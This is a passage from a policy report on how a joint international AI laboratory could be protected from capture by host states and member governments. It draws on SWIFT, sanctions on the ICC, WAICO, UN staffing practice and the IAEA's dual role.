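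Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use SWIFT as a main example in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each new user gains most by connecting where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. A state with a hub on its soil also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub, and the Treasury had both.

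Moving the data weakened the United States' ability to monitor payments but did much less to limit its power to cut banks off from SWIFT. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the EU ordered it to, while Congress was considering sanctions on SWIFT itself. In November 2018 it suspended several Iranian banks again, days after the United States had restored its sanctions, even though the EU opposed the American policy. The United States had this leverage wherever SWIFT kept its servers, because the banks that own SWIFT could not do without access to dollars.

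A host state's power over shared infrastructure may weaken with use, because states that fear being cut off can build alternatives. Russia and China have both built their own payment messaging systems, partly for this reason. A joint AI monopoly would make such alternatives illegal.

SWIFT was also a private company, so its files lacked the inviolability that an international organization's files normally have. A joint laboratory could have this protection, but its treaty would need to provide for it carefully. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the American statute on international organizations gives them only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover many commercial activities. A laboratory that supported itself by selling AI could therefore be sued regularly in American courts unless a treaty gave it broader immunity.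 It should also be wary of renting computers, because the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, lets authorities demand data that an American provider controls even if the data is stored abroad.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, is based in The Hague. Its host, the Netherlands, has supported it, but its trouble comes from the United States, which is not a member.

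In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The order freezes the American assets of listed people and forbids anyone under American jurisdiction to provide them with money, goods or services. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was listed first. By the end of the year the list included eleven court officials, eight of them judges.

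A person on the list loses access to services well beyond the United States. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that a travel site had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. European banks also turned away listed officials, presumably because they feared for their own business in dollars. The court paid staff salaries in advance in case the United States sanctioned the whole institution.

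In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but Microsoft also said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Under either account, Khan could have lost his mailbox because of the sanctions. The accounts differ over whether Microsoft removed him or the court did so to protect everyone else's service, and the public evidence does not settle the question. The court evidently saw a risk either way, since in October 2025 it confirmed it would replace Microsoft's office software with a package from a German state-owned company.

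The sanctions made the court's work harder but did not stop it. That same month, the court convicted Ali Kushayb, a Sudanese militia leader. Its warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was still in force at the end of the year.

A good host did not help the ICC much, which is troubling for a joint laboratory. The court has a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands but no such agreement with the United States, where its software and its banks' dollars come from. A laboratory in Singapore or Switzerland that used American chips and cloud software would be exposed in the same way. It would need promises from every state that supplied something essential, including a promise not to sanction its staff.

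### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has a stronger position in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) than the United States has at the UN, at least on paper. China proposed the organization in July 2025 and will host it in Shanghai. It is also the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and receives other states' acceptances. That role is mostly clerical, but it adds to the impression that the organization belongs to China.

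Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among them. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported in 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Russia accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the day the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so one of the dates may be a mix-up. WAICO has already held its first meeting, in Beijing,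 according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Its planned work includes sharing technology, coordinating national strategies and running joint research and teaching. It would not operate a frontier AI laboratory or inspect those of others.

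WAICO's funding and voting rules are much less clear. A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI governance bodies and agreements. They gave one point for each of five features: a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO got one point, the same score as two declarations that have no organization behind them. The signed agreement and the list of members have since filled some of the gaps, but in August SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) still described leadership and governance as unfinished. In November the Chinese and Russian governments announced their acceptance of the agreement without giving figures for contributions or voting shares.

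WAICO's defenders point to the countries that other AI bodies leave out. At the Shanghai conference, UN Secretary-General Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, find some support for this view. Several Western-led bodies admit only states that share certain political values, while WAICO plans to admit any sovereign state. WAICO also got the top score for attention to the gap between rich and poor countries, which none of those bodies did. But its score is based on stated intentions, while the other bodies already have records.

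Iran's delegates in Beijing asked for affordable access to AI models and computing power, and complained of "unilateral coercive measures". A government under American sanctions has good reason to think Shanghai a safer place to meet than New York. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China also invited the United States to join, and Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* reports a similar invitation to the European Commission. Admitting these rivals would dilute China's influence, so the offers count somewhat in its favour, although China risked little if it expected both to decline.

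The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU state was among WAICO's first 29 signatories, but argues that the organization can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. One way would be training. Xi Jinping, China's president, has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, and officials who learn on Chinese systems may later buy them. The donor chooses what gets taught, much as donors of earmarked money to the WHO choose what it is spent on.

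Hosting the seat would give China the same control over visas that the United States has in New York. A Chinese court would be much less likely than the American one in 1988 to rule against its own government on such a political matter. Chinese law requires organizations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, so local employees and contractors would be in a difficult position.

None of this shows that China has captured WAICO, which has hardly done anything yet. The United States has hosted the UN, the IMF and the World Bank for eighty years, and few people think their location alone disqualifies them. WAICO's members can also leave, or work through the UN and other groups as Russia says it does, so even a captured WAICO would do limited harm. A laboratory with the same host, depositary and unsettled voting rules would be a far worse arrangement for the other members.

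### Who could enter, cut off or seize the data centres

The UN could move a debate to Geneva in two weeks, and SWIFT needed about two years to move its storage. A joint laboratory could not move a large data centre in any useful time. It would have to build another and find enough electricity for it.

A headquarters agreement could forbid the host's officials to enter without the director's consent, as the UN's does in New York, but the host would still control the road outside. Firefighters, grid engineers and building inspectors would also need access occasionally, and any of them could be an intelligence officer. Guards from several member states could keep out a few intruders. They could not stop an army, but they might delay it long enough for someone to destroy the encryption keys, without which stored model weights are useless. A model in use is harder to protect because the chips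 have to work on decrypted weights.

A host state could cut off the laboratory's utilities more easily than it could enter the building. The UN's agreement requires American authorities to treat the UN's needs as equal to those of essential government agencies if electricity, water or telephone services fail. That promise is generous for an office building, but a big data centre can use as much power as a city, and in a shortage the host government would be under great pressure to supply the city first. It might do so honestly, but the other members could not easily tell whether the shortage was a pretext.

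Nazi Germany once seized the headquarters of an international organization. The organization, now called Interpol, was based in Vienna when Germany annexed Austria in 1938. The Nazis removed its president and later moved the headquarters, with its files on criminals, to Berlin, where the security chief Reinhard Heydrich ran it. Historians disagree about how much the Gestapo used the files. Most member states stopped taking part and refounded the organization after the war. Members of an AI monopoly could not recover from a seizure as easily, because the host would have the chips and the buildings even if it did not have the weights.

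Other members would have some means of retaliating if they controlled things the host needed. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Nexperia was a company with no immunities, but the same logic would apply to a laboratory whose host depended on other members for replacement chips. That dependence would restore some of the reciprocity that international organizations lack. Spreading the data centres over several countries would have a similar effect.

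Members have the most bargaining power before they build. According to the text published by Université Laval, the treaty of INFOPÊCHE, a fisheries organization, placed the organization's seat in Abidjan. If Côte d'Ivoire had not ratified the treaty by the time it took effect, the organization's council could choose another seat by a two-thirds vote. A laboratory could go further and install no chips until the host had written the laboratory's immunities into its own law and the supplier states had given their promises.

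A small host like Singapore, which the MAGIC proposal suggests, would have less use for a stolen model than a great power would, and more to lose from the other members' anger. It would also be easier to bully. Austria could not protect Interpol's files from Germany, and the Netherlands has not been able to prevent ICC judges from losing their credit cards.

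## Personnel records: nationality, rotation and term limits

A government can gain control of an international organization by getting its own citizens into important posts. This is less public than refusing visas as a host state, and it may last longer. Two articles of the UN Charter are meant to prevent this. Article 100, which contains the ban on taking instructions that applied to UNMOVIC's inspectors, also forbids governments to try to influence the secretary-general and the staff. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main test in hiring, and adds that the UN should recruit from as many parts of the world as possible.

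### Posts that keep the same nationality

Every president of the World Bank has been an American and every managing director of the IMF a European, apart from acting heads. No rule requires this. It began as an informal understanding in the 1940s, and the United States and Europe together still have the votes to maintain it. In 2019 Europe's candidate for the IMF under this understanding, Kristalina Georgieva of Bulgaria, was 66, and the IMF's rules barred the appointment of anyone 65 or older. The members abolished the age limit so that she could be appointed.

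By convention, no citizen of a permanent Security Council member becomes UN secretary-general. The National's *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit* (2026) attributes this to concern that a major power could gain undue influence. But nationals of those five states hold many of the posts one level down. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) lists peacekeeping as reserved for France, political affairs for the United States, counter-terrorism for Russia and humanitarian affairs for Britain. China has held the department of economic and social affairs since 2007. When a former British minister took over humanitarian affairs in 2010, a source told the Guardian it would be unthinkable for Britain not to have one of the UN's top five jobs.

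The UN General Assembly resolved in 1992 that, as a general rule, a senior official's successor should not come from the same state, and that no state or group of states should have a monopoly on senior posts. Since then, five Frenchmen in a row have run peacekeeping and six Britons in a row have run humanitarian affairs, which makes nine successions in these two departments of the kind the resolution discourages.

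The secretary-general makes these appointments, and any permanent member can block a candidate for that office. In December 1996 France dropped its opposition to Kofi Annan, and early the next year a French diplomat took over peacekeeping. In 2016 some people speculated that Russia and China would want senior posts in return for accepting António Guterres, and in 2017 a Russian became the first head of the new counter-terrorism office. The timing suggests a trade in both cases, but nobody has published an agreement. A secretary-general may also have honest reasons for keeping the great powers involved in the UN's work.

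Compliance with the 1992 rule has clearly been poor, but it is harder to tell whether the favoured states got anything improper from their posts. The inquiry into the UN's oil-for-food programme in Iraq reported in 2005 that companies commonly asked UN staff from their own countries for help. This is evidence that staff came under pressure, but it does not show how often they gave in.

### Eighty senior posts over sixty years

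The UN's yearbooks for 1947 to 2007 list who held roughly eighty of the most senior posts each year. Dividing a country's share of those posts by its share of world population gives a rough measure of its advantage. The five most over-represented countries were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden held 4.3 per cent of the posts on average, while China held about 1 per cent.

The United States held more than 30 per cent of the posts in the early years, and its share fell until about 1980. But the West as a whole lost little. In 2007 Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still held 47 per cent of the posts, although they had only 12 per cent of the world's population.

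Differences in dues account for about 70 per cent of the variation between countries in senior posts, and differences in population for only about 11 per cent. Dues follow national income almost exactly, so this could mean that countries get posts by paying more or that rich countries have more qualified applicants. Diplomatic effort seems to matter too. When a country's share of the world's embassies rises by one percentage point, its share of senior posts tends to rise by 0.6 or 0.7 points.

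A government may not mind losing a post if an ally's citizen gets it. The following sum takes account of this:

A(j) = Σ p(i) · s(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of senior posts that country i holds, and s(i, j) is how closely countries i and j vote in the General Assembly, from −1 for constant opposition to 1 for constant agreement. Suppose Americans hold 20 per cent of the posts, friendly countries with a similarity of 0.2 hold 50 per cent, and opponents with a similarity of −0.6 hold the remaining 30 per cent. The American score is 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.18 = 0.12, slightly favourable.

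The actual American score fell below zero around 1980. Citizens of countries that were American allies in 1950 had taken most of the posts that Americans lost, but those countries no longer voted with the United States. The United States still did better than it would have if countries had held posts in proportion to their populations.

This calculation assumes that officials think the way their governments vote. A Finn who has worked in New York for thirty years may share few of the current Finnish government's views. The scores therefore measure opportunities for influence better than actual influence.

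The evidence that leaders bring in their compatriots is firmer. In 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country's professional staff grew about 4 per cent a year faster when one of its citizens was head or deputy head. A country with 100 professionals in an agency would gain about 20 extra over a five-year term. The number of locally hired support staff did not change in the same way, and the country's staff had not been growing unusually fast before the appointment. The leader's home country also gave the agency more in voluntary contributions, and donors can often supply people for the programmes they fund. Countries that voted like the leader's country at the UN also gained staff.

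Some of this may be harmless, since a new head naturally hires people whose work she knows. But if the staff stay on after she leaves, a few years in charge can give her country a lasting advantage.

A balanced staff list can also hide an unequal division of work. *Individuals in Institutions* (Clark, Dolan and Hanson, 2025) uses data on the backgrounds of 3,643 World Bank project leaders and 431 IMF representatives. Both lenders tended to send people with Western nationalities and elite degrees to richer and more powerful countries. Clark and colleagues argue that managers do this to win those countries' cooperation, because officials there judge representatives by these traits. Célestin Monga, a Cameroonian economist at the World Bank, wrote that at least one European country refused to work with him because he was African.

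### The UN's desirable ranges

The UN calculates how many posts each member ought to have. The midpoint of a country's "desirable range" is:

midpoint = B × (0.40 / N + 0.55 · c + 0.05 · q)

B is the number of posts to share out, N is the number of members, c is the country's share of UN dues and q is its share of the population. The first term gives every member the same number of posts. A United Nations report puts this at 7.25 each for 3,500 posts and 193 members.

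The formula for allocating posts, which the WHO also adopted, gives dues eleven times as much weight as population. The United States pays 22 per cent of the dues and has about 4.2 per cent of the world's people. Its midpoint is about 438 posts: 7.25 for membership, 423.5 for dues and about 7.4 for population. The range extends 15 per cent either way, so the United States should have between about 372 and 504 posts. India has nearly 18 per cent of the world's people but pays only about 1.1 per cent of the dues, so its midpoint is about 60.

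*Geographical diversity*, a page from a UN staff-selection manual, says the ranges cover only about 3,600 posts, roughly a tenth of the Secretariat's staff. These are mostly professional posts funded by the regular budget. The Joint Inspection Unit (1996), a UN oversight body, notes that interpreters and translators normally don't count. Nor do staff paid from donors' voluntary contributions. A government can therefore fund a programme, see its own citizens hired to run it, and stay within its range. The formula also counts a junior statistician the same as a department head.

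The UN publishes each country's position relative to its range online, and department heads have pledged to fill at least half of their vacant geographical posts from countries with too few staff. Across the wider UN system, secretariats became more representative of the world's population between 1997 and 2015. The ranges may have helped, but they have little effect on the senior posts that powerful members care about most.

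### Staff on loan

UN peacekeeping grew quickly in the early 1990s, and headquarters did not have enough people to run it. Governments lent it hundreds of staff, many of them military officers, free of charge. Most came from rich countries, which could afford to keep paying them. Developing countries objected that their own citizens were losing influence to people who had not gone through normal recruitment. In 1997 the General Assembly told the secretary-general to phase out the use of lent staff, except for short periods in urgent or highly specialized work. Nearly all the lent staff had left by early 1999.

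The UN followed this rule much more closely than the one on senior posts. The Assembly could easily check compliance by asking how many borrowed staff remained, and the secretary-general could end the loans without taking a prestigious job away from a permanent member.

The UN lost expertise because member states ended the loans of staff without paying for enough replacements. In 2000 a panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi found that headquarters had 32 military officers to plan for and guide 27,000 troops. Governments still sponsor some staff by paying for young professionals to work in UN agencies for a few years.

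Staff lent by governments depend on those governments for their next job, as UNSCOM's inspectors did. The Soviet Union went further and treated its citizens at the UN as part of its foreign service, and they relied on Moscow for their careers. A US Senate committee, which was not neutral, claimed in 1985 that about a quarter of the Soviets in the Secretariat were intelligence officers.

Even staff whom the UN employs directly can come under pressure from their own governments. In the early 1950s American investigators questioned the loyalty of Americans at the UN, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed several who refused to answer questions about communism. The UN's administrative tribunal awarded some of them compensation. The United States did not want to pay, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had to honour the awards.

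### Choosing and refusing a secretary-general

A candidate for secretary-general needs nine of the fifteen votes in the Security Council and no veto from any of its five permanent members. The General Assembly then appoints the candidate. The term lasts five years, and a secretary-general who wants a second term has to satisfy the same five states again.

In November 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt, though the other fourteen members of the Security Council voted for him. American officials complained that he was too slow to reform the UN. He had also quarrelled with Washington over Bosnia and published a UN report on Israel's shelling of a UN compound at Qana, in Lebanon, which the United States had wanted him to hold back. President Clinton was running for re-election that year, and Boutros-Ghali was an easy target for Republicans.

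The veto was legal, and a secretary-general has no right to a second term. But it showed his successors that one permanent member could end their careers, even if all the others supported them. The veto power has also been useful in upholding the usual maximum of two terms, which is only a custom because the Charter sets no limit, according to Better World Campaign's *UN Secretariat* (2025). When the Austrian Kurt Waldheim sought a third term in 1981, China vetoed him sixteen times (Hindustan Times, *End the UNSC control on picking the next UN chief*).

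By early December 2026, less than a month before Guterres was due to leave, the UN had not chosen a new secretary-general. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports on the Security Council's tenth secret straw poll, held on 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, had eleven members in favour and four against, including two permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, including one permanent member. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had seven in favour and eight against, including three permanent members.

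Eleven supporters would be more than enough without the veto. A permanent member can use the veto to block people it dislikes, but not to install a favourite whom another permanent member opposes. The veto also rewards candidates for offending none of the five, which is a poor test of independence. Because the ballots are secret, the other members don't know for certain which states to blame.

Some diplomats speculate that a current under-secretary-general might act as caretaker if the council fails to agree in time, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried. Several under-secretaries-general come from permanent members, so a deadlock could leave the UN led by someone the convention would exclude from the post.

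Grossi's candidacy created another problem because he was still running the IAEA a year after Argentina nominated him in November 2025. During that year he reported on Iran's nuclear programme to a board that included the permanent members, each of which could deny him the job he was seeking. Three of them still opposed him, so any attempt to please them failed. But critics can reasonably suspect a director in that position, even if every report is honest.

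### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the OPCW, which inspects chemical plants and checks that states destroy their chemical weapons. Its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000 for a second term due to end in 2005. In early 2002 the United States demanded that he leave, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organization. Iraq would then have had to accept OPCW inspectors, which would have weakened the American argument for war.

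When he refused to resign, the United States asked the executive council for a vote of no confidence but didn't get the two-thirds it needed. It then called a special conference of all the members. With American dues in doubt, the conference dismissed him in April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so slightly fewer than half of the participating states supported the dismissal.

Bustani complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many other bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that an international organization's head cannot be independent if the members may remove him at will before his term ends. The tribunal awarded him his lost salary and €50,000 in moral damages.

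Bustani did not get his job back, and the United States had already invaded Iraq by the time of the ruling. The ruling set a useful precedent, but it cost the United States almost nothing because the OPCW paid the damages. A tribunal with the power to suspend his dismissal until it had heard the case would have protected him better.

The American motive remains disputed. Poor management is a legitimate reason to remove a director, and some members may have believed the charge. But the United States never had to prove the charge before an impartial body, and the director's unanimous re-election two years earlier makes it look weak.

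### Eighteen years at the FAO

Edouard Saouma of Lebanon ran the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) from 1976 to 1993. Each FAO member has one vote for director-general, however much it contributes, and at that time the office had no term limit. Soon after Saouma took office, the FAO set up a programme of small technical grants under his control. Western donors accused him of using these grants, and jobs, to win the votes of poorer countries. Several large donors opposed him in 1987, but he won a third term.

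The grants paid for real agricultural work, and many developing countries supported Saouma because he defended their interests against the donors. His critics have not shown that he bought particular votes. But he could give money to the governments that decided whether he kept his job, which is a bad arrangement whoever the director is. It also lets small states take part in capture, since a leader can build a majority from members that each want something fairly cheap.

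His successor, Jacques Diouf of Senegal, also served eighteen years. The FAO now limits a director-general to two four-year terms, but this limit took effect only after the two men had led the organization for a combined 36 years. A term limit is easiest to agree on before anyone holds the post, because a sitting leader and his supporters have reason to delay it.

The Board of Peace, which President Trump launched in January 2026, has no term limit for its chairman. The UN Security Council had endorsed the board in November 2025 as part of a plan for Gaza, but Trump has said that it may take on other conflicts. Its charter names Trump as chairman, and he leaves office only if he resigns or the executive board unanimously finds him incapacitated. The Bretton Woods Project's *Bretton Woods Observer* (2026) describes him as chairman for life and cites Politico's report that he can approve members,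 choose his successor and veto majority decisions.

His position therefore doesn't depend on his remaining president of the United States. A later American government might belong to a body that a private citizen controls. Since the charter grants these powers openly, using them is not in itself capture as defined here. States that join have accepted bad terms, and Britain, France and Germany declined to join.

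The board also gains credibility from an older institution, the World Bank. The Bank's president, Ajay Banga, sits on the board's executive board with the US secretary of state and Trump's son-in-law, and the Bank hosts the board's reconstruction fund for Gaza. Banga calls the Bank's role operational rather than political. An official at the Bank told the news site Devex that without the Bank's name, investors would see a highly politicized project.

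### Directors and engineers in a joint laboratory

A joint AI laboratory would need to guard against both a Saouma and a Bustani affair. A single long, non-renewable term for its director would help with both. The president of the European Central Bank serves a non-renewable eight-year term, and in 1990 two former UN officials, Brian Urquhart and Erskine Childers, proposed a single seven-year term for the secretary-general. Under such a rule, members could not threaten to deny a director a second term, and the director would have no reason to trade favours for re-election.

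The director would still want a job afterwards, as Grossi's case suggests. The treaty could bar her from government posts and other international offices for several years and pay her a generous pension instead. Seven years is a long time in AI, and if the members chose badly, they would need a way to remove her for serious misconduct. A court, rather than a simple majority, would decide whether the charge was true, and it would have to act within days because a director facing dismissal could copy the model weights.

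Rotation among the staff has greater drawbacks. Weiss (2009), who has both worked for the UN and studied it, argues for greater turnover and a younger, more mobile staff. This would make it harder for one country's citizens to settle permanently into a department. But experienced people are hard to replace. The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years, and it has had to make exceptions to rehire inspectors.

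An AI laboratory would have a further reason to keep its engineers, because anyone who left would know how to build a system that nobody outside was allowed to build. With no lawful competitor to hire them, some might be tempted to join a government's secret project. The laboratory could instead break up national groups by moving people between teams, which would keep their knowledge inside.

Quotas by nationality would be least useful if they covered the whole staff. If a laboratory with thirty members and 1,000 professionals used the UN's formula, each member would get about 13 posts for its membership alone, and some small countries might not have 13 qualified researchers. A member that paid 40 per cent of the budget and had 4 per cent of the members' combined population would get about 235 posts. Even with that seemingly moderate share, three of its nationals could be enough to steal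 the weights if they ran the servers that stored them.

Nationality may also be a poor guide to loyalty among AI researchers, many of whom have built their careers outside the country where they were born. There is weak evidence that mixing nationalities need not harm an organization's work. Among fourteen UN bodies, those with staff from fewer countries tended to get lower performance ratings, although the sample is too small to show that the mix of nationalities caused the difference.

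The laboratory could therefore hire most researchers on merit and apply strict national limits only to the few posts that control the weights, the safety tests and the security logs. The treaty should bar anyone from succeeding a compatriot in those posts, without the qualifier "as a general rule". For the most dangerous actions, such as copying a model, the laboratory could require two people from different countries to approve each step. They might still collude, but a government would need to recruit another country's citizen as well as its own.

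## Institutional histories: bodies that both promote and police a technology

An organization can become biased because its own tasks conflict, even if no country's citizens control its key posts. A technology is easier to spread if people think it's safe, but policing it means reporting when it isn't. The IAEA does both, and so would a laboratory that built AI and certified its own models. The United States and Japan each had a nuclear regulator tied to the promotion of nuclear power and later separated the two, so their experience gives some idea of what separation can achieve.

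### The IAEA's bargain

The IAEA's statute, in force since 1957, requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The agency promotes nuclear technology partly through technical cooperation, which gives member states training, equipment and advice, and polices it through safeguards, the inspections and records that account for nuclear material.

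Promoting and policing nuclear technology are parts of one bargain, since few states would have accepted inspectors in return for nothing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 extended this bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and in exchange they kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA Bulletin (2005), the agency's magazine, describes a system of rewards and benefits for states that give up weapons.

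Members pay for the two tasks differently. Safeguards are funded from the regular budget, which comes from members' dues and has recently been a little over €400 million a year. Verification takes nearly two-fifths of it. Technical cooperation relies mainly on a separate voluntary fund of just under €100 million. Developing countries have long complained that inspections have secure funding while aid depends on donors' goodwill, and they have often supported more inspections only in return for more aid. When members agreed in 2003 to a large rise in safeguards spending, they also raised the target for the aid fund.

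Promotion and policing can also compete inside the IAEA. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, argues that conflicting goals sometimes slow the adoption of better detection tools, and that it is unclear which goal should take priority. He credits the agency with detecting only one of the violations he reviews, North Korea's. But members had also given the inspectors narrow powers. Before the 1990s, inspectors mostly visited sites that a state had declared, so they would probably have missed secret programmes even if the agency had no promotional role.

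### Aid and weapons programmes

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, tested whether the IAEA's aid encourages the weapons programmes that its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Earlier research had studied nuclear help between governments and ignored the IAEA's technical cooperation, the most widely available kind. Brown and Kaplow compared the aid that states received with whether they pursued nuclear weapons, and looked separately at projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. Some of its steps can also yield material for a bomb. States that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

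This does not establish that the aid caused the weapons programmes. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle help, and researchers cannot fully control for a hidden motive. Only about twenty states have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so a few cases can sway the estimate. The finding also does not extend to the many projects in medicine, farming and safety.

Other research is more reassuring. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia under Tito, argues that foreign help with civil nuclear programmes may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* gives much of the credit to outsiders who intervened because they feared that energy programmes would lead to bombs. If that is right, promoting a technology can be fairly safe, but only while somebody polices it vigorously.

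The IAEA has not been very selective about whom it helps. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists aid to states outside the NPT between 1997 and 2007. In the same period, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which Washington classed as sponsors of terrorism, received more than $55 million. The agency has to help these governments because they are members, even though it treats some of them as suspects.

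When the board did become selective, it faced the opposite complaint. In 2007 it cancelled or suspended some of Iran's aid projects after the Security Council ordered limits on nuclear help to the country. Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela were among the countries that objected that the programme had become a political tool, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might lead to proliferation.

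There is also some statistical evidence that countries at odds with the United States receive more aid while they sit on the IAEA's board or after they make concessions on non-proliferation. The bargain was meant to reward concessions, but giving more aid to board members looks more like buying votes, which would be closer to capture.

### The 1959 agreement with the WHO

Critics accuse the IAEA of using a 1959 agreement to silence the WHO about the health effects of nuclear accidents. Under the agreement, when either organization plans a programme on a subject in which the other has or may have a substantial interest, the first "shall consult the other with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement" (WHO, *Agreements with Other Intergovernmental Organizations*).

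According to the news agency IPS, IndependentWHO, a coalition of campaign groups, says the agreement makes the WHO "subservient" to the IAEA and keeps it from taking any initiative to protect health. *Fukushima, Chernobyl Raise Questions about WHO's Role* (Global Issues, 2011) reports that the group blames the agreement for the WHO's alleged inactivity on radioactive contamination. Sherman, in *Chernobyl*, calls the relationship between the two agencies a delicate balance between cooperation and collusion. The WHO replied that the agreement does not stop it from acting independently, according to The Independent.

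The wording supports the WHO more than its critics. The clause requires the two organizations to consult and try to agree, but it does not forbid either to go ahead if they fail. It also binds both equally, so if it amounted to a veto, the WHO could use it to block the IAEA's nuclear programmes. The same article preserves the WHO's right to carry out international health work, including research, "in all its aspects".

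The WHO's 1948 agreement with UNESCO also provides for adjusting matters by mutual agreement, but only when there is doubt about which organization is responsible. Its agreements with the International Labour Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization have no such clause. The WHO therefore gave the IAEA somewhat more say than it gave other agencies.

The article on confidentiality is more useful to the critics. It lets either organization withhold information if sharing it would betray the confidence of whoever supplied it or interfere with "the orderly conduct of its operations". The organization that holds the information decides whether either condition applies. The IAEA could therefore lawfully refuse to give the WHO a government's data on a reactor accident, but the article gives it no power over what the WHO publishes from its own data.

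The WHO could also end the agreement. If talks on revising it fail, either side can terminate it at the end of any year with six months' notice. Campaigners held a daily vigil outside the WHO's offices from April 2007 but struggled to win support from its member states, according to Mines and Communities. Most WHO members also belong to the IAEA, and many run nuclear reactors or would like to. They may prefer a WHO that defers to the IAEA, or they may think the agreement is harmless.

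### What happened after Chernobyl and Fukushima

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet government eventually asked for an outside assessment. According to an IAEA background document, the agency coordinated the assessment, which involved about 200 experts and the relevant UN organizations. So a body with a mandate to promote nuclear power led the early international work on the accident's effects on people's health.

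The project reported in 1991 that it had found no illness it could attribute directly to radiation, though it warned that thyroid cancer might increase later. The next year, doctors in Belarus reported in *Nature* that thyroid cancer had risen sharply among children. Keith Baverstock, a radiation specialist at the WHO's European office, and several colleagues published a letter in the same issue supporting the finding. The early assessment looks too reassuring in hindsight, but the agreement did not stop a WHO employee from helping to correct it.

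The best evidence of suppression concerns a WHO conference in Geneva in 1995, attended by some 700 people. Campaigners complain that the promised proceedings never appeared. They report that Hiroshi Nakajima, the WHO's director-general at the time, blamed the organization's legal ties to the IAEA in a 2001 television interview. He was in a good position to know, but he was speaking six years later, and the WHO had published results from its own Chernobyl projects in 1996. The proceedings of a 2001 meeting with experts from both agencies also went unpublished. The Independent reported that Margaret Chan, a later head of the WHO, promised to look into the reason.

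The two organizations later worked together in the Chernobyl Forum, along with other UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. In 2005 the forum concluded that the great majority of people in contaminated areas were unlikely to suffer health effects, according to Global Issues' *U.N. Downplays Health Effects of Nuclear Radiation* (2013). It estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from radiation exposure, a figure critics thought far too low. WHO's *Health effects of the Chernobyl accident and special health care programmes* says the two agencies helped spread the forum's findings through a project that focused mainly on the accident's psychological and social effects.

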